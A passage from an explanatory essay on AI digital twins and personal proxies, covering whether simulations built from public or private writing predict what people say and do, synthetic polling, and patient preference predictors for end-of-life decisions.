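Each participant would then answer new questions twice, once in a post to followers and once in a message to a friend. Half would write the post first, and the two answers would be weeks apart so that people didn't simply repeat themselves. Both twins would answer for both audiences. The experiment also needs two reference points in each setting:

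- a twin that knows only the person's demographics, which shows how much a model can predict without anything the person wrote
- the person's own answers when asked again in front of the same audience, which give the test-retest ceiling

How accurate a simulation can be depends on how consistent the person is, so this ceiling should be measured separately for public and private settings. People may be more consistent in public, where others can hold them to what they said, or more consistent with friends.

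Here is how the results might look. The numbers are invented, and they are correlations across people.

| Basis for the prediction (invented numbers) | Answers to followers | Answers to a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Public text | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Private text | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| The person's own repeated answers | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The private-text twins score 0.38 in both settings, which seems to show that the audience makes no difference to them. To compare the settings fairly, we should look at how much of the distance between the two reference points each twin covers:

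share covered = (twin − demographics) ÷ (ceiling − demographics)

For public-text twins answering followers, that is 0.30 ÷ 0.60, or 50 percent. The full set is:

| Basis for the prediction (invented numbers) | Answers to followers | Answers to a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | 50% | 20% |
| Private text | 30% | 40% |

The loss from crossing settings is the difference between the two twins in a column, because they answer the same questions and have the same ceiling. Using private text instead of public text to predict public answers lowers the score by 20 points (from 50 to 30), and using public text instead of private text to predict private answers also lowers it by 20 (from 40 to 20).

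Reading along a row gives the wrong figure for the effect of a mismatch between a twin's data and the test, because the audience also affects how predictable the answers are. When the audience changes from followers to a friend, the share covered falls by 30 points for the public-text twins and rises by 10 for the private-text twins. The average for the two kinds of twin falls from 40 to 30 percent, so answers to a friend are somewhat harder to predict overall. That accounts for 10 points of the public-text twins' drop, and the mismatch accounts for the other 20.

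If the disposition view is right, crossing should cause little loss, and both twins should do much better than demographics. If current models capture little of the individual, all four shares should be close to zero, so there would be hardly any loss to measure. A large loss in both directions, as in the invented table, would show that the audience matters a good deal. It wouldn't show that private words are closer to how people act, because each twin would be doing best with the audience it learned from.

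That would take a third test, on choices that neither followers nor friends can see, like the donations in Braghieri's experiment. If private-text twins predicted such choices clearly better than public-text twins, that would be strong evidence for the performance view. If the two did equally well, private archives would have little advantage for predicting what people do.

The researchers would also have to decide whether to match topics between the public and private texts. If Joan posts about the charge but never mentions it to her sister, her private-text twin may get the question wrong because it lacks the information. Matching topics would remove this problem and isolate how people adjust what they say about a given topic. But people also adjust to an audience by leaving subjects out, and anyone building a twin in practice would have to use the archive as it is. It seems best to run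 the experiment both with and without matching.

The test would need many participants. The invented gaps between twins are 0.12 and 0.14. With 12 participants, as many as Shi and colleagues simulated, a correlation of 0.38 on one question has a standard error of about 0.26, which is too large to distinguish those gaps from chance. With 1,000 participants, the standard error is about 0.03.

### The nearest existing studies

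No one seems to have run this experiment with language-model twins, but some studies have done parts of it. *VIKI* (2025) compared the personalities that 1,200 technology workers and enthusiasts displayed on GitHub, LinkedIn and X. The great majority had scores that differed between platforms by at least one point on at least one trait, most often neuroticism between LinkedIn and X. But all three platforms are public, and some of the differences may be errors in the software's estimates.

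Programs that identify authors can become much less accurate when the setting changes. Wang (2023), in *Authorship identification under domain shift*, reviews a controlled experiment in which a program's accuracy fell from 100 to 44.6 percent when the training and test texts came from different domains. Wang recommends studying the same authors across several genres. For much the same reason, simulations trained on private messages need to be tested on public writing, and vice versa. These results concern writing style, though, rather than opinions.

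In the closest study, *Different Affordances on Facebook and SMS Text Messaging Do Not Impede Generalization*, Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) collected Facebook posts and text messages from the same 120 Americans. The content clearly differed, as people posted about leisure and pleasant feelings but used messages to make plans and keep conversations going. The researchers then trained simple statistical models on one kind of text and tested them on the same kind or the other. The table gives the correlations between the models' predictions and participants' survey answers about themselves.

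| Trait | Posts to posts | Messages to messages | Posts to messages | Messages to posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Depression | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Stress | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

Predictions of life satisfaction and stress seem to have improved when models were trained on one kind of text and tested on the other, which is suspicious. Liu and colleagues kept the person being tested out of the training data when both kinds of text were the same, but apparently not when they differed. A model could therefore have learned someone's stress score along with their wording in messages, and then recognised that wording in their posts.

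Another of their tests avoids this problem by using models that earlier researchers had trained on other people's Facebook posts. The correlation for depression was 0.36 from posts and 0.29 from messages, and for stress it was 0.21 and 0.18. Only age and gender were clearly harder to predict from messages. This moderately supports the disposition view, since some signs of how people are doing appear in both kinds of text. But with 120 people the study could easily have missed a moderate drop in accuracy, and the typical participant supplied 12,800 words of posts and only 3,607 of messages. Participants had also installed the recording app themselves, so they knew someone was collecting what they typed.

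The study tested moods and demographics, and scored both kinds of text against the same survey. It didn't examine opinions or what people said or did in each setting. A twin could estimate Joan's stress equally well from her posts and her messages but find her view of the charge in only one of them.

Central bankers might be good subjects for a test that covers opinions. In *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, Helm and Dassori (2026) simulated 17 of the officials who set American interest rates. They pooled speeches, testimony and press conferences with transcripts of closed meetings, which made up 32 percent of the material. A program matched simulated answers to the intended official far more often than chance. Together, the simulations correctly predicted whether the committee would raise, hold or cut rates at 69 percent of meetings, compared with 47 percent for always guessing the most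 common outcome.

Helm and Dassori mixed the two kinds of text, so we can't tell from their results which kind helped. Someone could build two simulations of each official, one from each kind, and test both on speeches and on meetings. But the material starts in 2006, long after the committee agreed to publish its transcripts, so even in the closed meetings the officials knew the public would eventually read what they said.

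## What simulated survey respondents can and cannot report

Survey respondents have an audience too, so a twin that correctly predicts what Joan tells a pollster about the driving charge has matched what she says to a stranger. The more people adjust their answers for the pollster, the less accurately those answers reflect their views. How well the answers predict conduct depends on how often people do what they say.

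### Answers for an interviewer

By changing how they ask questions, survey researchers can measure part of the adjustment people make to their answers. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, randomly assigned recent university graduates to a telephone interviewer, an automated voice system or a web questionnaire. They asked about the graduates' time as students, including things people don't like to admit, and checked the answers against university records. Graduates reported sensitive information more often and more accurately on the web than to an interviewer, and the automated voice fell in between. Park and colleagues' interviewer was also an automated voice, so their participants may have held back a little even though no human was listening.

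Such differences also appear on subjects that aren't embarrassing. ICMA's *social desirability bias and mode effect* describes a Pew Research Center comparison in which phone respondents were 18 percentage points more likely than web respondents to report satisfaction with family life, and 14 points more likely to say that gay men and lesbians face a lot of discrimination. A twin built from someone's phone answers would probably seem happier at home than one built from the same person's web answers.

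A list experiment hides each person's answer even from the researchers. Half the participants see four harmless statements and report how many are true of them, but not which. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I oppose the driving charge". If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.4, about 30 percent of people oppose the charge. If only 22 percent say so when asked directly, the direct question understates opposition by about 8 points.

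Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, combined 30 years of list experiments and found that this bias was typically under 10 percentage points and in some areas close to zero. They argue that people misreport only if they have someone in mind who might learn or guess their answer, think this person prefers a particular answer, and expect some bad consequence if they don't give it. For most survey questions, at least one of these conditions is probably missing.

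This is fairly good news for anyone who wants to estimate a total. It is less help with a twin of Joan, because a list experiment estimates how many people hid their view without identifying any of them. The estimate is also imprecise. With 1,000 participants whose counts have a standard deviation of about 1, its standard error is about 6 percentage points, compared with at most 1.6 for a direct question, so a bias of 5 points could easily go unnoticed.

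### Claims to have voted

Turnout is one of the few survey answers that researchers can check for a given person, because American states record who voted, but not whom they voted for. In *Validation* (2012), Stephen Ansolabehere and Eitan Hersh compared survey answers with these records across all fifty states. Non-voters who said they had voted tended to be politically engaged and to have resources, such as education, that usually go with voting. Respondents misreported only on questions where one answer looked better than the other.

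Allyson Holbrook and Jon Krosnick tried the list method on the same question in 2010. In a telephone survey, it lowered the share of people who said they had voted, but in eight internet surveys it made no clear difference. This fits the finding that the graduates were more candid on the web.

False claims to have voted distort both the scoring and the training of simulated twins. Suppose Ana follows politics closely but was ill on election day, and she tells a survey that she voted. Her data suggest a likely voter, so her twin also answers that she voted and is scored as correct because its answer matches hers. A twin that answered truthfully that she stayed at home would be marked wrong. Training on thousands of such survey answers would teach a model to repeat the false claim for the people most likely to make it.

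People also misjudge what they'll do. Dimock (2026) writes in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* that surveys measure candidate preferences fairly accurately but predict turnout poorly, because people "tend to report aspirations rather than realities". Someone who sincerely expects to vote isn't hiding anything from the pollster, so even a perfectly private questionnaire wouldn't correct this error.

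### Attitudes and acts

The best-known study of the gap between what people say and what they do is the sociologist Richard LaPiere's *Attitudes vs. Actions* (1934). From 1930, he travelled widely in the United States with a young Chinese couple at a time of strong prejudice against Chinese people. They went to 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and only one turned them away. Six months after each visit, he wrote to ask whether the establishment would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, more than nine in ten said no.

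The study has serious flaws. About half of the establishments never replied, and the person who answered the letter may not have been the one who had served the couple. The letter also asked about Chinese people in general, but the staff had met a well-dressed, friendly couple who spoke good English and often had a white professor with them. The owners might have refused other Chinese customers.

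It is also weak evidence for the idea that people perform in words and show their real attitudes in deeds, because the clerk had an audience and turning guests away to their faces is unpleasant, while refusing them by letter is easy. The polite act may have been the performance, and the hostile letter may have been closer to what the owner felt. Even so, a model meant to predict whether the couple would get a room should still have predicted that they would.

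Later research found a smaller gap between attitudes and behaviour than LaPiere's results suggest. In *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (1995), Stephen Kraus combined 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38 between people's attitudes and their later behaviour. In eight studies that compared specific with general attitudes, the correlation was 0.54 for attitudes toward the act itself and 0.13 for more general ones. Joan's opinion of voting for this charge should therefore predict her vote much better than her opinion of clean air.

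These figures limit what a twin can learn from stated attitudes alone. Kinzinger and Hartmann's best twins correlated with people's answers at 0.59. If a twin's answers are related to people's acts only through what those people say, its correlation with their acts would be about

0.59 × 0.38 = 0.22

This figure is rough because the two numbers come from different questions and different people. A twin could also do better if its data included habits, such as Joan's drives to work.

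### Tests against recorded behaviour

Most published tests of twins use only questionnaires. Park and colleagues also had people play games with real money, and the simulations predicted their choices no better than the average choice did. The *OPeRA* dataset (2025) is closer to everyday life. It combines questionnaires about volunteers with recordings of what they clicked while shopping online, so researchers can test whether a model predicts a particular user's next action. The models tested got most of those actions wrong. However, an exact click is harder to predict than a purchase, and the volunteers had agreed to be recorded.

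For voting, the data for a better test already exist. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, gave a model people's turnout histories from voter files, along with other facts about them, to help it predict their survey answers. A researcher could instead withhold the record of the latest election and ask each twin whether its person voted. The same check wouldn't work for vote choice, because ballots are secret.

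Election results can be used to test the totals from simulated polls. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* checked synthetic polls against the results of 14 races. The synthetic polls' typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 points for averages of ordinary polls from the same day. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this outcome, but the election results are public. Election results can't show whether any simulated voter matched a real one, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in a total.

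### Saying you would buy something

Companies have the clearest interest in what people do, but the most encouraging result for them is about stated purchase intent. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025), a study by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, used 57 surveys in which 9,300 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy a new personal-care product. The researchers gave a model each person's demographics, showed it the same product and asked it the same question.

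When the model had to pick a number from 1 to 5, it mostly picked 3, while real people mostly picked 4 or 5. The researchers had it write a short reply instead. Software compared the reply with five reference sentences, one for each point on the scale, and gave each point a weight based on how similar its sentence was to the reply. "I'd probably buy it" might count partly as a 4 and partly as a 5. With GPT-4o, the similarity between the simulated and real distributions of answers rose from 0.26 to 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match.

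Maier and colleagues also checked whether the simulated surveys ranked the products as people did. They split each survey's participants into random halves 2,000 times and measured how well the average ratings from the two halves correlated across the 57 products. The simulated averages correlated with the human averages about 90 percent as strongly. Without demographic information, Gemini gave an even more realistic spread of answers but reached only 50 percent, compared with 92 percent when it had that information. A simulated survey can therefore produce a realistic spread of answers while ranking products much less accurately.

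None of this shows that anyone would buy the products, which were hypothetical. Real participants rated them 4.0 on average, and the average varied little between products. Apparently, people said they would probably buy almost anything. The 90 percent figure doesn't correct for this, because both halves of a survey contain people who overstate their interest in the same way. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that simulated consumers can't fully capture things like tight budgets.

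If people overstate their interest equally for every product, the ranking of products by stated interest is still right, and a company can use it to choose which of 57 ideas to develop. But the ranking will be wrong if people overstate their interest more for a refillable bottle because buying one sounds responsible. Either way, a company needs sales figures to decide how many bottles to make.

The method might also work less well for other products. The researchers adjusted the reference sentences by hand to suit these 57 surveys, and they suspect the model did well because its training data contained many discussions of products like the ones surveyed.

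### Why more twins don't remove a shared bias

A large enough sample of twins will cancel out the errors that differ from twin to twin, but not the errors they share.

Suppose each twin's answer equals its person's real opinion plus two errors. One is a shared bias b, such as a pull towards the answer that sounds better to a researcher. The other is particular to the twin. It averages zero, has variance σ² and is independent of the other twins' errors. The average of n twins then misses the people's average opinion by b plus the average of the individual errors. Squaring this gives three terms:

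b² + 2b × (average individual error) + (average individual error)²

Over many repetitions the middle term averages zero and the last averages σ² ÷ n, so

expected squared error = b² + σ² ÷ n

With a bias of 0.3 and a variance of 1, the result is:

| Number of twins | From the bias | From individual errors | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.0001 | 0.0901 |

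Using a hundred times as many twins reduces the expected squared error by about a tenth, and no number of twins could bring it below 0.09. Similarly, when Morris and colleagues increased their simulated sample from 500 to 5,000 people, its average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

A poll of real people has the same weakness, since interviewing ten times as many people by phone wouldn't make their answers more candid. Digital twins trained on those answers inherit the bias, and the model adds its own. The two biases could cancel out by chance, but a researcher would need to know the true figure to tell.

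Simulated respondents can answer consistently when a survey is repeated and still not match people's answers. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) reports on a survey about plant-based meat that Jahn, Klinke and colleagues repeated in three successive weeks with real and simulated respondents. Respondents generated by the best method passed 86 percent of the consistency checks, compared with 87 percent for people. But agreement between simulated and human answers stayed below 0.50 on average under nearly all conditions.

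A shared bias does less harm to comparisons. If Joan's neighbours overstate their support for the charge by 0.3 in both March and June, subtracting one average from the other removes the 0.3 and leaves the real change. This fails when the pressure to adjust answers changes over time or differs between groups. Braghieri's moderate and conservative students adjusted their public answers more than liberals did, so comparing the groups' public answers would have given a wrong result even with a large sample.

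### Simulated publics

Much of the commercial interest is in simulating whole populations. Companies often call the simulated respondents digital twins too, but researchers usually judge them by their results as a group, as they do with personas.

The Pew Research Center tested synthetic surveys against the kind of high-quality polling it conducts. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) report that the synthetic surveys estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same report, adds that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

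Morris and colleagues' simulations were more accurate on subjects that pollsters often ask about. Their strongest system, which drew simulated people from census data, came within 2.1 points of real surveys on approval of President Trump but missed by 12.8 points on awareness of recent events in Venezuela. An earlier version, based on the demographics and party of 1,500 real respondents, put the wrong side ahead on a question about local building rules, and almost none of its simulated people answered "don't know". A question about a city's driving charge is more like the one about building rules than the one about Trump's approval.

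Even if every total is right, the simulated people may hold combinations of opinions that real people don't. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey participants, then examined how the simulated answers to different questions were related. The table shows results for one survey on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. A value of 1 would match the real participants.

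| Measure | Qwen3.8 | Gemma 4 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between opinions on unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of opinion within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

Across three surveys, simulated respondents' opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's, and party affiliation explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. The strongest model's results were the most extreme, but it answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more uniform.

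Real people agree with their party less consistently than simulated respondents do. Many Democrats disagree with their party about taxes or the climate, particularly if they don't follow politics closely. The models may be more consistent because they learned from public text, and people with strong, consistent views write more of it. Bang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but in Morales and Samahita's experiment, moderates were the least willing to have their opinions posted under their names.

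Morris and colleagues found the opposite error, in which simulated Democrats and Republicans were both too close to an even split. This may be because separate statistical models assigned each simulated person's party, ideology and past vote, which could produce Democrats who had voted for Trump. The direction of the error therefore seems to depend on how researchers build the sample, so a standard correction is unlikely to work.

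Making the models' answers more random lowers the correlations, but it also makes the simulated respondents change their opinions more often than real people do. In the survey on climate and taxes, real participants switched sides on an issue in 8.1 percent of cases over ten days. Qwen personas with the added randomness did so in 14.9 to 18.1 percent of cases.

Bang and colleagues had more success when they gave each persona a level of interest in politics, a set of values and some lasting disagreements with its party. With Qwen, this brought the correlation between unrelated issues to 1.10 times the human level and kept the answers about as consistent as people's. But they drew these traits at random and note that they aren't matching individual respondents. A simulated city could therefore have the right number of people who like clean air and vote against the charge without representing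 Joan accurately.

### When matching public answers is enough

For some purposes, a simulation only needs to capture the public performance, as long as it accurately predicts the answers people would give to others. Someone testing a draft questionnaire wants to find questions that people will misread or all answer alike. A researcher filling gaps in a survey wants the answers the missing participants would have given, including any that were less than candid.

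Testing messages is a harder case. Bang and colleagues simulated an experiment in which people read about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus before saying how much the government should spend. Ordinary demographic personas run on Qwen reproduced the pattern of effects quite well (a correlation of 0.85) but reacted more than five times as strongly as people did. A campaign might use such a simulation to choose which of several messages to try first, but not to estimate how many people the message would persuade.

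Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes a study by the survey platform Prolific that reached a similar conclusion. Prolific compared simulated respondents, some of which used interview transcripts, with 996 Americans, and recommended the simulations for exploratory work rather than measurement. Prolific has a commercial interest in this advice because it recruits human participants, but the advice also fits the Colgate-Palmolive results, where the simulations ranked ideas well but nobody compared the rankings with sales.

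Before a public hearing on the charge, officials in Joan's city may want to know which arguments residents will make in front of their neighbours. A twin built from Joan's posts could be very useful for that, since she would probably talk about clean air and faster buses. Officials who want to forecast the referendum would do better to ask real residents in private and find out how many of them drive to work.

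## What a personal proxy can be trusted to decide

A pollster can use digital twins that are wrong about individuals, as long as their errors cancel out in the total. A personal proxy, an AI system authorised to speak, negotiate or decide for a particular person, has to be right about that person. If Joan's proxy turns down a job she would have taken, an opposite mistake by someone else's proxy doesn't help her. A proxy also has to deal with questions the person never discussed, since a decision the person has already stated only needs to be passed on.

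### Answers in new situations

*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models handle such questions. In a questionnaire, 54 people rated their support for policies on healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (the rules on what people may build where) and said how much various reasons mattered to them. They then said what they would think if the facts were different, for example if camera operators kept footage for only two days and checked it only after a problem. A chatbot also interviewed them about their reasons. The models received the interviews but not the answers they had to predict.

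The test had 1,742 items. In 356 of them, the model had to infer a belief the person already held, such as whether more reliable technology makes cameras more acceptable. In the other 1,386, it had to predict a rating after the facts changed. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 2 points on a ten-point scale or 1 point on a five-point scale.

| Basis for the prediction | Current beliefs, % correct | New situations, % correct |
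|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 51.89 | 43.12 |
| Most common answer | 65.77 | 58.18 |
| Best model | 77.56 | 68.61 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 84.84 | 85.66 |

A system that added retrieved interview passages to the full interview scored best on current beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, now an old model, scored best on new situations. The best score was higher for current beliefs partly because the most common answer is right more often there. But the best systems also covered more of the distance from that answer's score to the test-retest ceiling, 62 percent for current beliefs and only 38 percent for new situations. These percentages are rough because the ceilings come from just 13 people.

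Longer interviews didn't reliably improve predictions. Li and colleagues gave models from five question-and-answer pairs to the whole interview. The whole interview raised accuracy on current beliefs by about 5 points, which could be chance, but no length changed accuracy in new situations by more than 1 point. Li and colleagues suggest that many people give their decisive reasons early and then elaborate. Removing or moving the decisive exchanges hurt predictions more than replacing later ones with unrelated text. On healthcare and surveillance, longer interviews made a model more confident in its wrong predictions.

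Predicting whether a view would change was harder than predicting its direction. On healthcare, GPT-4o got the direction of a change right 89 percent of the time, but whether any change occurred only 49 percent of the time. Models usually erred by predicting no change. An interview shows what someone cares about, which is often enough to work out the direction. If Joan complains about the cost of driving, halving the charge will make her less hostile to it, if it makes any difference at all. Whether it would change her vote depends on how close she already was to changing it, which she may never have had a reason to say. A proxy needs this information because many decisions are yes or no.

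The results on changes of topic are worse news for proxies. These are GPT-4o's scores on new situations:

| What the model received | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| The person's interview on the same topic | 63.1 |
| The person's interview on another topic | 44.6 |
| Another person's interview on the same topic | 39.3 |
| Demographics only | 39.8 |

Only the first of these clearly beats random guessing. Knowing how someone reasons about cameras helped very little in predicting what they would say about zoning. All the answers were also self-reports about imagined situations, and people don't always do what they say they would.

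### Predicting a patient's wishes

Doctors sometimes need a decision from a patient who can't make one. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stops. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

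In many countries, relatives in this position must use substituted judgment, which means choosing as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have decided from the moral claim that others should follow that decision. To answer the factual question, Earp and colleagues propose fine-tuning a language model on the patient's own emails, blog posts and social media posts, along with any available health records and questionnaires, and asking it what the patient would want. The model would also estimate how sure the patient was, and how much she would have wanted her family involved.

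The best argument for using a predictor of a patient's wishes is that relatives often get them wrong too. According to *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), relatives misrepresent the patient's wishes in about a third of cases. Earp and colleagues put relatives' accuracy only slightly above chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best. Talking beforehand may not help much. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites research in which such conversations made relatives less likely to say they didn't know, but apparently no more accurate. Some patients have no relatives to ask, and relatives who do have to decide may be haunted by the decision. A predictor could therefore be useful even if it made quite a few mistakes.

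The objection closest to Joan's case is that people write posts and emails for other purposes and other readers. One critic, Rahimzadeh, says many users post "only the version of their life they want others to see". Suppose S once praised a dying friend for never giving up. She may have written that to comfort the friend's family, and it is weak evidence of whether she would want a feeding tube.

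Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, accept that social media often misrepresents people, but note that they had also proposed other sources. They cite research in which people who feel able to express their "true self" online post more often and more revealingly, so software might be able to tell whose posts are candid. They also argue that the same problem arises outside social media. Someone planning future care may stress family or religious values and play down a wish for personal freedom because other people will learn what she said.

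Advance instructions do have an audience, but they at least address the medical question, which even a candid post about a divorce does not. HugAgent's models did poorly when they had to switch topics, which suggests that irrelevance may be a bigger problem than insincerity.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, turns the point about relevance into a dilemma. If the patient's writings contain a relevant wish, her family would do better to read it. If they don't, the model will repeat what people in general tend to say, but in the patient's voice. The dilemma seems too simple, because writings can contain a lot of evidence about a wish without stating it. Park and colleagues' interviews often gave a basis for inferring answers that participants never stated. A model might combine scattered hints better than a distressed husband could.

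Marchegiani's stronger point is that a family can't tell from the model's answer whether it rests on such hints or on a guess. Earp and colleagues suggest that the model could give its reasons, such as an old email in which the patient said he would never want to live without being able to communicate. That would help a good deal if the family could read the email themselves, since language models sometimes make things up.

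### Tests on treatment choices

*Patient preference predictors revisited* describes a technological race towards increasingly personalised predictors, and researchers have begun to test the idea. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The predictions were right up to 70.6 percent of the time. Two of the researchers who developed the predictor, Starke and Jox, had earlier criticised Earp and colleagues' proposal.

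The percentage means little without the share of people who wanted resuscitation, but the participants' partners answered the same question less accurately than even the simplest of the three models, which used only demographics. This supports the claim that relatives are poor judges, but not the claim that a predictor needs someone's personal writings, since none of the models used any.

Sim and colleagues tested a proxy built on GPT-4o. Fifteen adults told the system what they valued and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives quarrelling at the bedside. In each one, they chose whether to have resuscitation before seeing the system's recommendation and reasons. They agreed with the recommendation in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7 percent. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised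 Patient Preference Predictor)*, the web page of a Singapore team developing such a tool, quotes this figure for the team's early prototype.

The 86.7 percent figure overstates how well the system predicted participants' choices, because in 9 of the 65 cases the participant had first chosen the opposite and then switched to the system's recommendation. The recommendation matched the original choice in only 56 of 75 cases, or 75 percent. Based on the choices that Sim and colleagues published, giving everybody the most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53. A difference of three cases could easily be chance, so the trial doesn't show that the system had learned anything about the individuals.

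Predictions about real patients are harder to test. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* describes a project at the University of Washington whose developer can verify a prediction only if the patient survives and later confirms it. Such a test would exclude patients who died after refusing treatment. Survivors may also have changed their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably, so even a perfect record of what S wanted last year could differ from what she wants now.

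### Which self to follow

Medical proxies act for people who can't speak, but companies also want to sell proxies to people who are merely busy. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, describe a firm, Tavus, that turns people's emails and social media histories into what it calls "high-fidelity personality replications", for uses including customer service. They object to the term "digital twin" because it promises a likeness that these systems don't achieve. Allaire's agent already talks to his employees in his place. Such a proxy has to behave as the person would in front of colleagues, which may differ from how they would act alone.

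In a meeting, the proxy should usually say what the person would tell colleagues. Joan tells her colleagues that her view of the driving charge depends on the details. A proxy that announced her opposition would be right about her vote, but it would still fail her by revealing what she had chosen not to tell her manager. The more private messages a builder uses, the more such secrets the proxy can reveal.

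Models may also fail to stick to the person's position. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) summarises trials in which models played assigned characters in simulated political debates. The characters drifted towards the model's own default views, and groups of models converged more strongly than groups of people. If Joan, Ana and Tom each sent a proxy to a staff meeting, the proxies might agree on a plan that none of them would have accepted.

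To negotiate for someone, a proxy needs both the person's public position and their private limit. Suppose Joan is selling her car and tells buyers she won't take less than $5,000, but she would accept $4,200. A proxy trained on her messages to buyers would refuse an offer of $4,600, and she would lose a sale she wanted. A proxy given her real minimum should use it to decide which offers to accept, while still telling buyers she won't take less than $5,000. Current simulations may lack the bargaining skill this takes. Peng and colleagues' twins were too trusting, and Park and colleagues' simulations did badly in games for real money.

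Votes are harder to delegate, because a person may disagree with her own conduct. A proxy should follow the position she endorses on reflection. Joan votes against the charge in the booth, and there is some case for copying that, since a secret ballot lets people vote for reasons they wouldn't defend in public. But if she thought it over and decided that her posts were right and her vote was selfish, a proxy that kept voting her old way would be overruling her. However, a model can hardly know what she would conclude before she has reflected, and once she has, she can say how she wants to vote.

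The same standard suits medical decisions. A man might skip his pills whenever he is alone and wish he didn't. A proxy that followed his unobserved conduct would refuse treatment he wishes he would accept. Earp and colleagues aim to capture the preferences a patient held or endorsed when last able to decide. That covers both the skipping and the wish, so a builder would still have to choose between them. Choosing the wish seems right, although people may also endorse a flattering picture of themselves that they could never live up to.

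### Remedies

Labelling data by audience addresses the risk of mistaking a performance for a settled wish. Marchegiani notes that fine-tuning discards information about who the patient was writing to, when, and whether the patient was joking. She proposes software that searches the patient's writings and shows the family the exact words, with their date, context and source, sorted by whether they support or oppose a treatment. The family could then see that S's remark about never giving up came from a message of condolence. But labels can't supply a wish that S never expressed, and knowing that Ana was talking to her manager doesn't show how much she softened her view.

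Asking the person directly supplies missing information, as long as somebody does it in time. *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (2020) suggests using a model only to choose the questions. In its example, a man's cancer may return, so the software asks whether his wishes would change if he had a year to live, and then if he had a month. Such questions are meant to find the point at which someone changes their mind, which HugAgent's models were so bad at finding. NUS Medicine's tool now also learns from scenarios that it puts to the person. But the person is still answering for an audience, and the answers can go out of date.

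A person who can correct their proxy can fix its wrong inferences, including any drift towards the model's own views. In one method that *From Weights to Words* (2026) tests, a program infers someone's preferences from a series of choices, states its three main inferences in plain language, and lets the person affirm or remove each one. A patient could likewise affirm or remove each statement in a draft of her advance instructions, which is the most direct way to find out what she endorses.

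Showing a person her proxy's recommendation can also change her mind. In Sim and colleagues' trial, the system's recommendation differed from the participant's choice 19 times, and in 9 of those the participant ended up siding with the system. They may have seen something they had missed, or they may have been swayed by a fluent argument. Either way, the proxy will look accurate afterwards because the person now agrees with it. Asking participants again some weeks later, without showing the recommendation, would help to tell which explanation is right.

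Limiting a proxy to reversible choices doesn't prevent any of these errors, but it makes them cheaper. The average cost of letting the proxy decide is

chance of a mistake × cost of the mistake

Suppose the proxy is wrong 30 percent of the time, roughly the error rate of the best model on HugAgent's new situations. If Joan needs 10 minutes to move a badly timed meeting, she loses an average of 3 minutes per booking, which may be less than she would lose by being interrupted with a question. The proxy should ask before selling her car, though, if a mistake would mean accepting $1,000 too little, because the average cost would be $300.

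Some choices are harder to reverse than they look. Joan can cancel a meeting, but she can't make her manager forget what her proxy said in it. She also can't undo a mistake she never hears about, such as an invitation the proxy declined for her, so the proxy would have to keep a record that she reads.

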